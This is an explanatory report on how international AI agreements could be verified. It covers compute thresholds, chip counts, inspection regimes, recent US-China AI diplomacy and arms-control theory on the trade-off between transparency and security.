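# Verifying AI agreements so that the leading states are bound as strictly as others

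## What is AI verification, and what would it mean to bind every state equally?

AI verification is any process that parties to an agreement on artificial intelligence use to judge whether the others are complying. The agreement might cap the size of the models that companies may train, require tests before a release, or forbid some military use. The United States and China, which have the most AI computing power and the most capable models, have no AI agreement that includes verification, so nearly all work on the subject is still at the design stage. Much of it borrows from nuclear arms control, where American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors visited each other's missile bases to count weapons.

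This section uses two terms from arms control. The inspected state is the one showing that it complies, and the inspecting state is the one checking. In a reciprocal regime each party is both. A realistic standard of proof also comes from arms control. Negotiators have generally wanted to detect a breach that matters early enough to respond, and nobody expects inspectors to catch every breach. A hundred thousand undeclared chips in one building may change a great deal, while fifty in a laboratory basement break the rules but change very little.

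### Why the checks attach to chips

Developers need data, algorithms (the methods by which a model learns) and compute (specialized chips and the processing they do) to build an advanced model. An agreement could in principle limit any of these, but most proposals choose compute because data and algorithms are information, which is very hard to inspect. The text for training a leading model fits on a handful of hard drives, and anyone with one copy can make another. An algorithmic advance may be a page of mathematics or something a dozen researchers carry in their heads. An inspector who searches a building and finds neither has learned almost nothing, because a copy could be anywhere.

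AI chips are physical objects with serial numbers. Each one costs tens of thousands of dollars and gives off heat as it runs. Developers run tens of thousands of them together in data centers, which are large buildings that need their own substations and cooling plants, take many months to build and are visible from orbit.

Compute also has a unit. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and engineers estimate the size of a training run with a simple rule of thumb:

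training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 33 trillion tokens therefore takes about 10²⁶ FLOP.

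An inspector can also calculate the same quantity from the hardware. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but achieves 40% of that in practice. Ten thousand such chips would perform about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP in a day and take about 290 days to complete the run just described. A hundred thousand chips would take 29 days. So an inspector who knows the number and type of chips a state has can estimate the largest model it could train in a given time without reading any code.

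Chips also suit verification because few firms make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading ones. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, using extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Sales records from a few companies would cover much of the world's AI compute.

How far they would go in China is less certain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under license, because China was trying to build its own supply. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying the Chinese effort was "probably many years behind". He was defending American export controls and may have been optimistic. Whatever the lag, chips from an all-Chinese supply chain will not appear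 in Nvidia's or TSMC's records, so somebody would have to count them in China.

Counting chips by location can also mislead. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing time. A count of the chips in China would miss that rented compute. An agreement therefore has to specify whether to count chips by location, owner or user.

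A chip count puts a ceiling on how much computing a state could have done, but finding out what the chips were used for takes more evidence, because the same hardware can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. And as algorithms improve, developers need fewer FLOP to reach a given level of ability, so a limit that is adequate one year may be too loose the next.

### Where the evidence comes from

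A state can gather some of that evidence alone, without the other side's permission. Its satellites photograph construction sites and cooling equipment, its analysts follow purchases of chips and transformers, and its spies recruit insiders. Arms controllers call the satellites and sensors "national technical means". This kind of intelligence is good for finding large buildings, but it is a poor way to establish what the machines inside are computing.

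In a cooperative inspection, the inspected state first declares its data centers and the chips in each. Inspectors then visit to check the declaration against the racks, read the operating logs and talk to staff. This works only if the host state lets them in. It also faces the transparency-security trade-off, which is that monitoring revealing enough to prove compliance may also reveal what a rival can exploit.

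The remaining source is hardware. A device records the computing that takes place and signs the record with a cryptographic key, so that later tampering can be detected. Engineers can build the device into the AI chip (an on-chip mechanism) or place it elsewhere, for instance in the network equipment that connects the chips (an off-chip mechanism). An attestation is a signed statement from hardware that identifies the device and the software it is running. Its value depends on whether both governments trust the device, which depends on who designed it, who manufactured it and who has had physical access to it since.

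Each source of evidence covers gaps in the others. Suppose a state declares twelve data centers and a satellite picture shows a thirteenth building with the same type of cooling plant. Inspectors can go in and see whether it is a warehouse or holds, say, 80,000 chips. If they find chips, signed hardware records could show whether those chips have been training one very large model or serving customers. Nobody would have known where to send the inspectors without the satellite picture, and only the inspectors could confirm that every chip in the building was connected to a recording device.

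States do not have equal access to this evidence. The United States and China can watch each other from space, while most other governments would have to rely on one of them, on commercial imagery or on an international body. Even if a treaty gave every party the same right to use its own intelligence, most would have little intelligence of their own to use.

### Four things that "equal" can mean

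People who want AI rules to bind every state equally may want any of four things. Formal equality means the same written rule applies to every party. Equal burden means the rule causes each party about the same expense, delay and intrusion. Equal exposure means verification reveals about the same amount of sensitive information about each party. Equal consequences means a breach is judged and answered the same way whoever commits it.

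A rule can meet one of these and fail another. Suppose a treaty requires every party to accept ten data center inspections a year, and State A has 200 large data centers while State B has ten. The same text binds both states, and their burdens are nearly the same, since each must host and escort ten inspection teams. But their exposure differs, because A opens 5% of its sites each year and B opens all of them.

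The drafters could try to repair this by setting the quota at 5% of sites. A would still host ten visits, and B would host one every second year. The share of sites on view is now equal and the wording is still the same for both parties, but A carries twenty times the burden. (Even the exposure is equal only if the sites are alike. If A's best models are all in three buildings, a visit to one of those matters far more than a visit to the other 197.)

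Neither version of the quota addresses the consequences of a breach. If A supplies most of B's chips, A can halt deliveries if B breaches the agreement, but B may have no comparable response if A does.

The world's best-known inspection regime does not treat states equally, even on paper. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and place all their nuclear material under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The five recognized nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep their arsenals and open to the agency only the civilian facilities they choose. An AI treaty on the same pattern would also bind the United States and China less strictly than most other states.

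### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

None of the agreements between the United States and China on AI includes verification. By late November 2026 they had a dialogue, a channel for warnings about incidents, an unwritten understanding about military decisions and a promise of "joint guardrails". Neither government had said how it would check the other on any of them.

The record begins in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI risks but issued no joint statement. That November, President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that decisions to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. The Czech news site Centrum.cz recalls this precedent in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

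US-China contact increased in 2026, when Xi and President Trump met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced trade deals and agreements to improve communication on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Specialists writing after the Beijing summit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how much the newly announced channels would achieve. Asia Times (2026) cites a Reuters report of 21 July that the governments were planning an official AI dialogue, which they had held by 24 September. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called it their first, although the two governments had already held talks in Geneva.

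At the September summit, the White House announced that the US-China talks would be called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and would be held by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence." Trump and Xi also agreed on a bilateral channel for AI incidents (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*).

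Bessent gave the fullest account of the American plan on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of the technology. They would also be able to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He wanted the wider relationship to rest on "balance and reciprocity" and warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

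Of these plans, the exchange on testing comes closest to groundwork for verification, because two governments that test models in the same way could at least compare results. But Bessent spoke only of practices, and a government can share its methods while withholding every result. The incident channel depends on self-reporting. If a government chose to conceal an accident, the other would learn of it only through its own intelligence. A week after the speech, neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out.

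Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) leaders' meeting. In the Chinese account, published in English in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. A Chinese-language dispatch from the state news agency Xinhua, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump named "super intelligence" as a field for more cooperation. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", in the words of Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Both governments thus use the word reciprocity, but neither has said whether, for AI,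 it would mean the same text, the same burden or the same exposure.

The most specific result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". No written statement from the talks contains this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Centrum.cz observed that the American side has not explained how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might approve a whole operation once, or might have to confirm each strike. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no limits on military systems. More than a week after the summit, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

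The promise would be hard to check even with goodwill on both sides. Satellite images that reveal a data center can't show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it without thought. The records that might show this are among the last that any military would share with a rival.

Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China win the AI race, and he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to the NPR report in KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). VOA reported that he has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The two positions are compatible if he means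 a bilateral deal that involves no international body, though he has not said so.

Neither KJZZ nor VOA mentions a separate November session of the Super Intelligence Dialogue, so it is unclear whether the round due that month took place apart from the leaders' meeting. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

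## Do compute thresholds make equal rules fall mainly on the leading states?

A compute threshold is a quantity of training FLOP, or of chips, above which a rule applies. The rule is the same for every state but constrains only those whose developers exceed the threshold. In 2026 those developers are mostly American companies, followed by Chinese ones, so a high threshold falls mainly on the leading states. A low threshold affects many more countries. If the rule bans training runs above the threshold, states below it also have a grievance, because the leader will have trained its largest models before the ban began.

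### What a threshold means in chips

The rule of thumb for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) is enough to place a planned model above or below a line. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This run exceeds a threshold of 10²⁴ but not one of 10²⁵. The developer could increase the training text to about 24 trillion tokens before reaching the higher threshold.

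Analysts usually count AI hardware in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and might achieve 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 2,900 chips for 100 days, while 16 chips would need about 50 years. So nobody crosses 10²⁵ by accident, and a developer who wants to cross it in a reasonable time needs a building that other states might find.

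The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. The Act allows such models but gives their developers extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. These duties apply to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe as well as to European ones.

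A much stricter scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects AI far smarter than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains its draft treaty, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit is 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which means further training of a finished model and includes any training of models that predate the treaty. Runs above 10²² FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. States must also keep every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, in a declared and monitored facility.

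| Training FLOP | What happens above this level | Chips for a 100-day run | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Draft treaty: inspectors must approve the run | 3 | 18 days |
| 10²³ | Draft treaty: ban on post-training | 29 | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty: ban on all training | 290 | 5 years |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act: extra duties | 2,900 | 50 years |

The last column shows why the limit is 16 chips. Someone with an unmonitored cluster of that size would have to run it for about five years to break the 10²⁴ ban. (Scher and colleagues say a 10²² run would take 16 H100s about a week, which is right if the chips run at peak speed.) Chips run faster when they use less precise numbers, so a developer might claim that its low-precision operations should count for less. To prevent this, the draft either converts all operations to a standard 16-bit format or counts the raw operations, whichever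 gives the higher total.

Even these rules are not quite the same for everyone. A French laboratory planning a run of 10²³ FLOP would need permission from the American and Chinese governments. An American laboratory would need permission from the same two governments, one of which is its own. French inspectors would have no say in either case.

### Who is above the line

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated that the United States had received 72% of the world's AI chips since 2022, measured by computing power, and China about 10%, including the chips it makes itself. The estimate rests mainly on customs records, which work well for this because factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips. The American share is growing. It was 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

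China's share rises to about 18% if one counts chips, because Chinese companies rely more on weaker chips. Together, the two figures for China imply that the average AI chip there has about half the computing power of the average chip elsewhere. So a treaty that limited how many chips each state could have would be harder on China than one that limited H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large GPU clusters and China had 15%. That 15% comes from a list of known clusters and the later 10% from trade records, so the drop doesn't show that China fell behind. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese cluster figures as lower bounds because outsiders know little about China's computing infrastructure.

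The largest sites are even more concentrated. China has three of the roughly 60 largest AI data centers in operation or under construction (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). Epoch estimates that one of Huawei's large centers, at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If inspectors visited only sites above a certain size, they would spend most of their time in the United States.

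Large models show the same pattern. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train. American developers made 26 of them, Chinese developers four, French developers two and a Saudi developer one. That count is out of date, but the concentration seems to have lasted. The writer Dror Poleg adds up the estimated training compute in Epoch's database of notable models, and in his chart, last updated in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

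The Epoch list also shows that negotiators can choose which countries a rule binds, without naming any, by where they set the threshold. The largest estimate for a model from outside the United States was 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for the Chinese model GLM-4-Plus. A threshold of 4 × 10²⁵ would therefore have applied only to American companies. A threshold of 10²⁴ would also have covered DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5 72B, two Chinese models below the European line. Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models were above 10²⁴ in mid-2025.

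These figures are too rough for enforcing a treaty. When a developer publishes too little about a model, Epoch estimates the training compute from the model's test scores. In checks against models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch identified another 22 models that might have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP. Parties would need declarations or hardware records to settle such cases.

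So the leading states, above all the United States, do most of what a high threshold regulates. How heavily this burdens them depends on the rule. At the 2025 price, 2,900 H100s cost about $90 million, and a company that can afford them can probably afford a testing team. A new entrant with one model over the threshold needs much the same team but has less revenue to pay for it. Under a duty like the European one, American developers therefore pay most of the total cost but may find it easier to absorb than a newcomer would. A ban would affect the leading states differently, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their own proposal.

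### Does a cap freeze the lead?

States below the compute threshold may object that a cap protects whoever crossed it first. This objection is much stronger against a ban than against a threshold that only triggers duties, where it has little force because a latecomer can cross by doing the required tests.

The draft treaty stops new training above 10²⁴ FLOP but lets states go on using the models they already have. Epoch estimated that training Grok-3, an American model from February 2025, took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An Indian company that started after the treaty took effect could legally train with at most 1/460 of that compute. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its privileges only to states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967. The AI draft has no such clause, but its start date would to some extent also favor states that already had large models.

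Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the START treaty of 1991 as precedents for setting a limit below what the leaders already have. But both treaties made the leaders give up weapons they already had. The naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and Washington and Moscow each had to retire more than four thousand warheads. The AI equivalent would be deleting the models above the limit or locking them away. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can stop the use of models whose developers have published the weights (the trained parameters), because copies are everywhere. This is true of open models but doesn't explain why an American company should keep using a closed model that exists only on its own servers.

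How much a freeze would hurt a state depends on how far behind that state is when the freeze begins. Chinese models trail the best American ones by about six and a half months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, even though the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power. Epoch's estimates of each country's share of computing power imply a ratio nearer seven to one, possibly because the two sources count different things. If China can stay that close with so much less compute, a limit on compute would reduce the United States' main advantage and make Chinese developers' skill at getting more from fewer chips more valuable.

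China also has to compare the freeze with what would happen without it. The United States is gaining a larger share of new compute than its share of the total, so without a cap its hardware advantage will probably keep growing. Beijing may therefore prefer a permanent six-month lag to one that might grow to two years.

India is in a worse position. It has about 1.6% of the world's AI compute, according to an October 2026 explainer in Hindi by the news outlet ABP Live, which reports a worry that the country will end up only hosting foreign AI systems. A cap at 10²⁴ would make it hard for India to move beyond that role. Scher and colleagues suggest offering reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. India could then use AI, but it would remain a customer of the states that developed it first. The frozen-lead objection is therefore weak for China and strong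 for most other countries, at least while the leaders keep their old models.

### How the set of states above the line changes

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the training FLOP needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, matching a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen chips could do that in about seven months.

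To keep the same assurance, the parties would have to lower the cluster limit at the same rate. A limit of sixteen H100-equivalents would fall below two after two years and below one after three. A rule that began with giant data centers would then apply to small offices and eventually to home computers, in every country. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers wrong even if it were possible, which is one reason their treaty also restricts research into better algorithms. They also worry about sudden jumps, and cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced a 7.2-fold saving in compute on its own.

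If the threshold stays fixed, algorithmic progress helps the states below it. They can approach the abilities of today's leading models without crossing 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP, while the leaders remain under the cap. This weakens the frozen-lead objection, but it also makes the agreement less effective, because runs that nobody has to report would account for more and more of what the parties feared. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, which limits on training don't count.

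Growth in hardware, however, extends a fixed threshold to more developers. The amount of new AI computing capacity in the world is doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so without a cap more developers can afford runs above the threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have passed 10²⁶. Epoch's median projection is 235 models above 10²⁶ by 2030, but its pessimistic and optimistic scenarios range from 61 to 528, so the exact number is too uncertain to plan around. In all of these forecasts, though, a rule that initially covers a handful of companies comes to cover many.

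Drafters could keep the rule focused on the leaders by setting the threshold relative to the largest training run at the time. In Epoch's median scenario, only about 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. A relative threshold would suit a duty to test or report, but it would work poorly as a ban because the limit would rise every time the leader trained a larger model.

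The power to change a threshold therefore matters as much as its starting level. Under the draft treaty, the head of its technical body can change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council approves it. The council begins with two members, the United States and China, each with a veto. A state that joined later would accept a limit that those two could tighten without its consent.

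A developer might also split a run among many small sites. Twenty clusters of 15 chips each are all below the draft's limit, but together they have 300 chips and could in principle complete a 10²⁴ run in under 100 days, though slow connections between the sites would make it take longer. The draft therefore treats chips that work on the same job as one cluster, wherever they are. It also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, which makes it harder to fit a large model on small clusters. The legal definition of a cluster is sound but hard to enforce, because twenty small rooms are harder to spot in satellite images than one large data center. Hiding a few hundred chips is also easier for a state that already has millions, because it has more places to put them.

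Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose adding to AI chips a processor that can prove how the chips have been used. They expect small amounts of unregistered compute to escape this system, but they think it could probably still govern the most powerful models, which they consider the main danger. That is reasonable as long as the most powerful models need thousands of chips. If training costs keep falling by two-thirds a year, the unregistered compute will matter more each year. They do suggest that the parties monitor and renegotiate the thresholds.

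### States that host other countries' chips

Some states, most clearly Malaysia, have large data centers but few large models of their own. American companies such as Oracle were expanding quickly in Malaysia in 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025). CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described the country as on track to become the third-largest data center location in the world by 2026. The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Indonesia and Singapore have also based their AI plans on access to compute.

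As Lennart Heim points out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, users of AI chips can connect to them from another country. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Chinese users have access to the equivalent of about 4.6 million H100s in 2026, of which about 1 million are abroad and used remotely. The institute expects the remote part to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, but this forecast predates the American restrictions of 16 November on rented compute and may now be too high. On the 2026 estimate, counting only the chips inside China would have missed more than a fifth of the compute available to Chinese users.

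Suppose an American company owns 50,000 chips in Malaysia, and a Chinese customer rents 3,000 of them for 100 days. That is enough for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The state that has broken the treaty is Malaysia if the treaty assigns runs by location, the United States if by owner, and China if by user.

The draft treaty mostly assigns duties by jurisdiction, which in practice burdens the host state heavily. Malaysia would have to declare the data center, submit a register of its chips, admit inspectors and give 14 days' notice before moving any hardware. It would also be responsible for preventing forbidden training by any company on its territory, even if it has never trained a large model itself. But the American operator holds the records of what its customers run, and Malaysia may have neither the staff nor the bargaining power to get them.

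In January 2025, the Biden administration issued an export rule based on ownership. Approved American cloud companies could keep no more than 7% of their advanced computing in any one country outside a group of close allies, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) explains. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put at most 70,000 of them in Malaysia. The rule made the owner responsible for compliance, but it also let the US government decide how large Malaysia's industry could become without giving Malaysia a vote. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before its main requirements took effect.

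A treaty could instead divide the duties according to what each state can check. The state hosting a data center would declare it and let inspectors in, the owner's government would make the operator keep and hand over its usage records, and the customer's government would be responsible for the training run. Malaysia would then be in breach if it hid a data center, which its own officials can prevent, and China would be in breach if a Chinese company used a declared data center for a forbidden run.

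## Does equal inspection reveal more about the state in the lead?

An inspector who counts chips also sees how the owner has wired them together, and one who checks what a laboratory is training may learn how it trains. If the United States and China open their sites on the same terms, Chinese inspectors will see some methods that no Chinese laboratory has worked out, while American inspectors will see many that American laboratories already know, so equal access will reveal more to China. This objection comes mainly from realists, scholars who explain what states do by their pursuit of power and security. It is stronger if inspectors must watch the leader most closely because it could break out of an agreement fastest.

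### How closely inspectors must watch

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) use the transparency-security trade-off to explain why states pay for arms races when a treaty could give them the same balance of power for less money. They argue that fear of cheating isn't a full explanation, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect it. A deal has to be transparent enough to deter cheating, but also secure enough that the inspecting state would not rather exploit what it has learned.

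In their model, State A and State B bargain over a dispute in one period after another. B can secretly invest in arms, and A tries to find out. Suppose there are no inspections and A has only its satellites and spies. A deal is then possible if and only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

- δ is the discount factor, the weight a state gives to the next period compared with this one.
- λ is the chance that one period's secret investment gives B its new arms.
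- τ is the chance that A detects an investment that has not yet succeeded.
- S is the surplus, the value the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war.
- W is what B can expect from a conflict once it has the new arms.
- V is what B can expect if A catches it and the deal ends.
- k is what one period's investment costs B.

The right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from one period's effort minus its cost. The left-hand side is what B puts at risk. S is the most that A can offer B for complying, and B loses it if the new arms appear or A catches the attempt.

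If δ = 0.95, λ = 0.1, k = 0.05, S = 1 and W − V = 4, the temptation is 0.95 × 0.1 × 4 − 0.05 = 0.33. The deal holds only if 0.95 × (0.1 + 0.9τ) is at least 0.33, so A needs at least about a 27% chance of detecting the investment in each period. At that rate, a program that kept failing would go undetected for five periods in a row only about one time in five.

The required detection rate rises quickly with B's abilities. If B's chance of success doubles to 0.2, A must detect 68% of attempts. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a technically proficient state needs closer monitoring for nuclear weapons because a secret effort would succeed sooner. By this reasoning, the state with the most chips and the best methods would need the closest AI inspection. But a state that is already ahead may also have less to gain from cheating. If B's chance of success doubled but its gain halved, A would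 need to detect only 18% of attempts.

### How much inspection a deal can bear

If A's own intelligence is too weak, B can admit inspectors. A then detects more, but it may also learn things that would help it in a war or an arms race. The condition above must still hold, with the better detection rate in place of τ and with S and V adjusted for what A has learned. The deal must also meet a security requirement:

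1 + δX − k + δ[λW + (1 − λ)U] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

X is what A could expect from starting a conflict while B was still open to inspection. U is what B could expect without a deal if it expelled the inspectors, tried to arm and failed. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the two states have already settled by the time B can expel the inspectors. The right side is the total value of everything in dispute, which is 20 when δ is 0.95. What the two states could get by abandoning the deal must not add up to more than this total.

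Suppose, consistent with the earlier example, that an arms race would leave A with 17 of the 20 units and B with 2, and waste the remaining 1. B could expect 6 once it had new arms. X can then be no higher than 17.65, so a deal is possible only if inspection improves A's prospects by less than about 0.65. If inspection shifts 0.5 units from B to A, a deal is still possible, but the required detection rate rises from 27% to 33% because B, now weaker, has more to gain from arming. If inspection shifts 0.7 units, no deal is possible, however good the detection.

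Coe and Vaynman find that when inspection doesn't shift the balance of power, some level of it always makes a deal possible, no matter how tempting it is to cheat. The obstacle in their model is therefore the information that inspections leak. A government that completely distrusts its rival can still sign if the inspections are good and leak nothing of military use.

In Coe and Vaynman's main model, one state arms and the other inspects. They extend it in an online appendix to two states that can both arm, with similar results. A reciprocal AI agreement would therefore have to reveal enough about each state to reassure the other, without revealing so much that it threatens either state's security. If both must grant the same access, the state with more to lose from inspection sets the limit for both, and that limit may be too low to reassure its rival.

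### Iraq, the interwar powers and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three periods of history. One was Iraq between the Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003, when the weaker state feared exposure. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had hidden the weapons programs. That office also guarded Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had already penetrated the inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government can have good reason to keep inspectors out even when it has few weapons secrets to hide.

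Between the world wars, powerful states also feared inspection, in Britain's case partly because it would have shown weakness. The great powers limited large warships in this period but not armies or air forces. The naval treaties needed no inspections, because battleships took years to build in open yards and spies could count them. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspections, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. France insisted on inspection, but Britain refused, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and its ministers did not want others to see "the bareness of the cupboard". If France had seen how low they were, it might have doubted that Britain could keep its promise to defend France. The Americans worried that Japan would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines.

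During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that they could count by satellite. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, but the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks succeeded a few years later, after satellites improved. Intermediate-range missiles were too small and mobile to count that way. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized that it could not accept them itself. The two sides signed a treaty in 1987 after they designed narrower inspections that both thought safe. Negotiators can therefore change the trade-off by changing what inspectors are allowed to see, even if the weapons stay the same.

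These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so they matter even though they are few. But Coe and Vaynman judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said at the time, and an official who dislikes a treaty has a motive to exaggerate the danger of spying. In the 1980s, Soviet political leaders concluded that their own military had been doing something like this, resisting inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

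### Relative gains

The states in this model worry about what inspectors learn because it could affect a conflict. Many realists think states resent a rival's gains more generally. The classic statement is Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). Its central claim, quoted by the political scientist Lieshout, is that a state will stay out of an arrangement if its partners are likely to gain more, even if the state itself would benefit greatly. For example, a treaty might reduce the risk of an AI disaster for both the United States and China and still look bad in Washington if inspections cut the American lead from six months to two.

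Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepts this argument only in part. He finds that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states, but matters much less when there are more than two competitors or when the situation was not a prisoner's dilemma to begin with. (In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.) Robert Powell built a different model, in which states worry about a rival's gains when the rival could turn them into military force, and worry less when starting a war would do them more harm than good. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco replied that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument. He called Powell's model constructive but thought it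 left out other reasons for states to care about relative gains.

Snidal's point about the number of states is not very reassuring for AI, because the United States and China have nearly all the largest models. That is close to the two-state case, in which he agrees with the realists. Powell's point is more useful, because war between two nuclear powers would be extremely destructive. Washington should therefore be able to tolerate a smaller lead, unless it expects AI to defeat China's nuclear deterrent.

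### What inspectors could learn

How much information leaks depends on what inspectors can access. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes almost unlimited access, which it calls whole-lab inspection. Inspectors from the United States and China would each work inside the other country's leading companies. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, and question employees, but they could not change anything. According to the commentary, most AI companies already keep such records, and many record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so a company would mainly have to hand over read-only passwords.

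Such access should make it very hard to hide a forbidden training run. It would also expose almost everything a laboratory knows, and the harm from exposing a particular record would differ between the two sides.

| What inspectors see | What it could reveal about the leader | What it could reveal about the follower |
|---|---|---|
| Racks and serial numbers | Chip numbers, layout and connections | Smuggled chips, reliance on foreign suppliers, quality of domestic chips |
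| Records of chip use | Size and timing of the next model | Idle or failing hardware, how little compute it really has |
| Code and work logs | Algorithms, training methods, experiments that failed | Ways to get more from weak chips, any copying of the leader's models |
| Model files | Weights that a rival could use at once | How far its best unreleased model lags |

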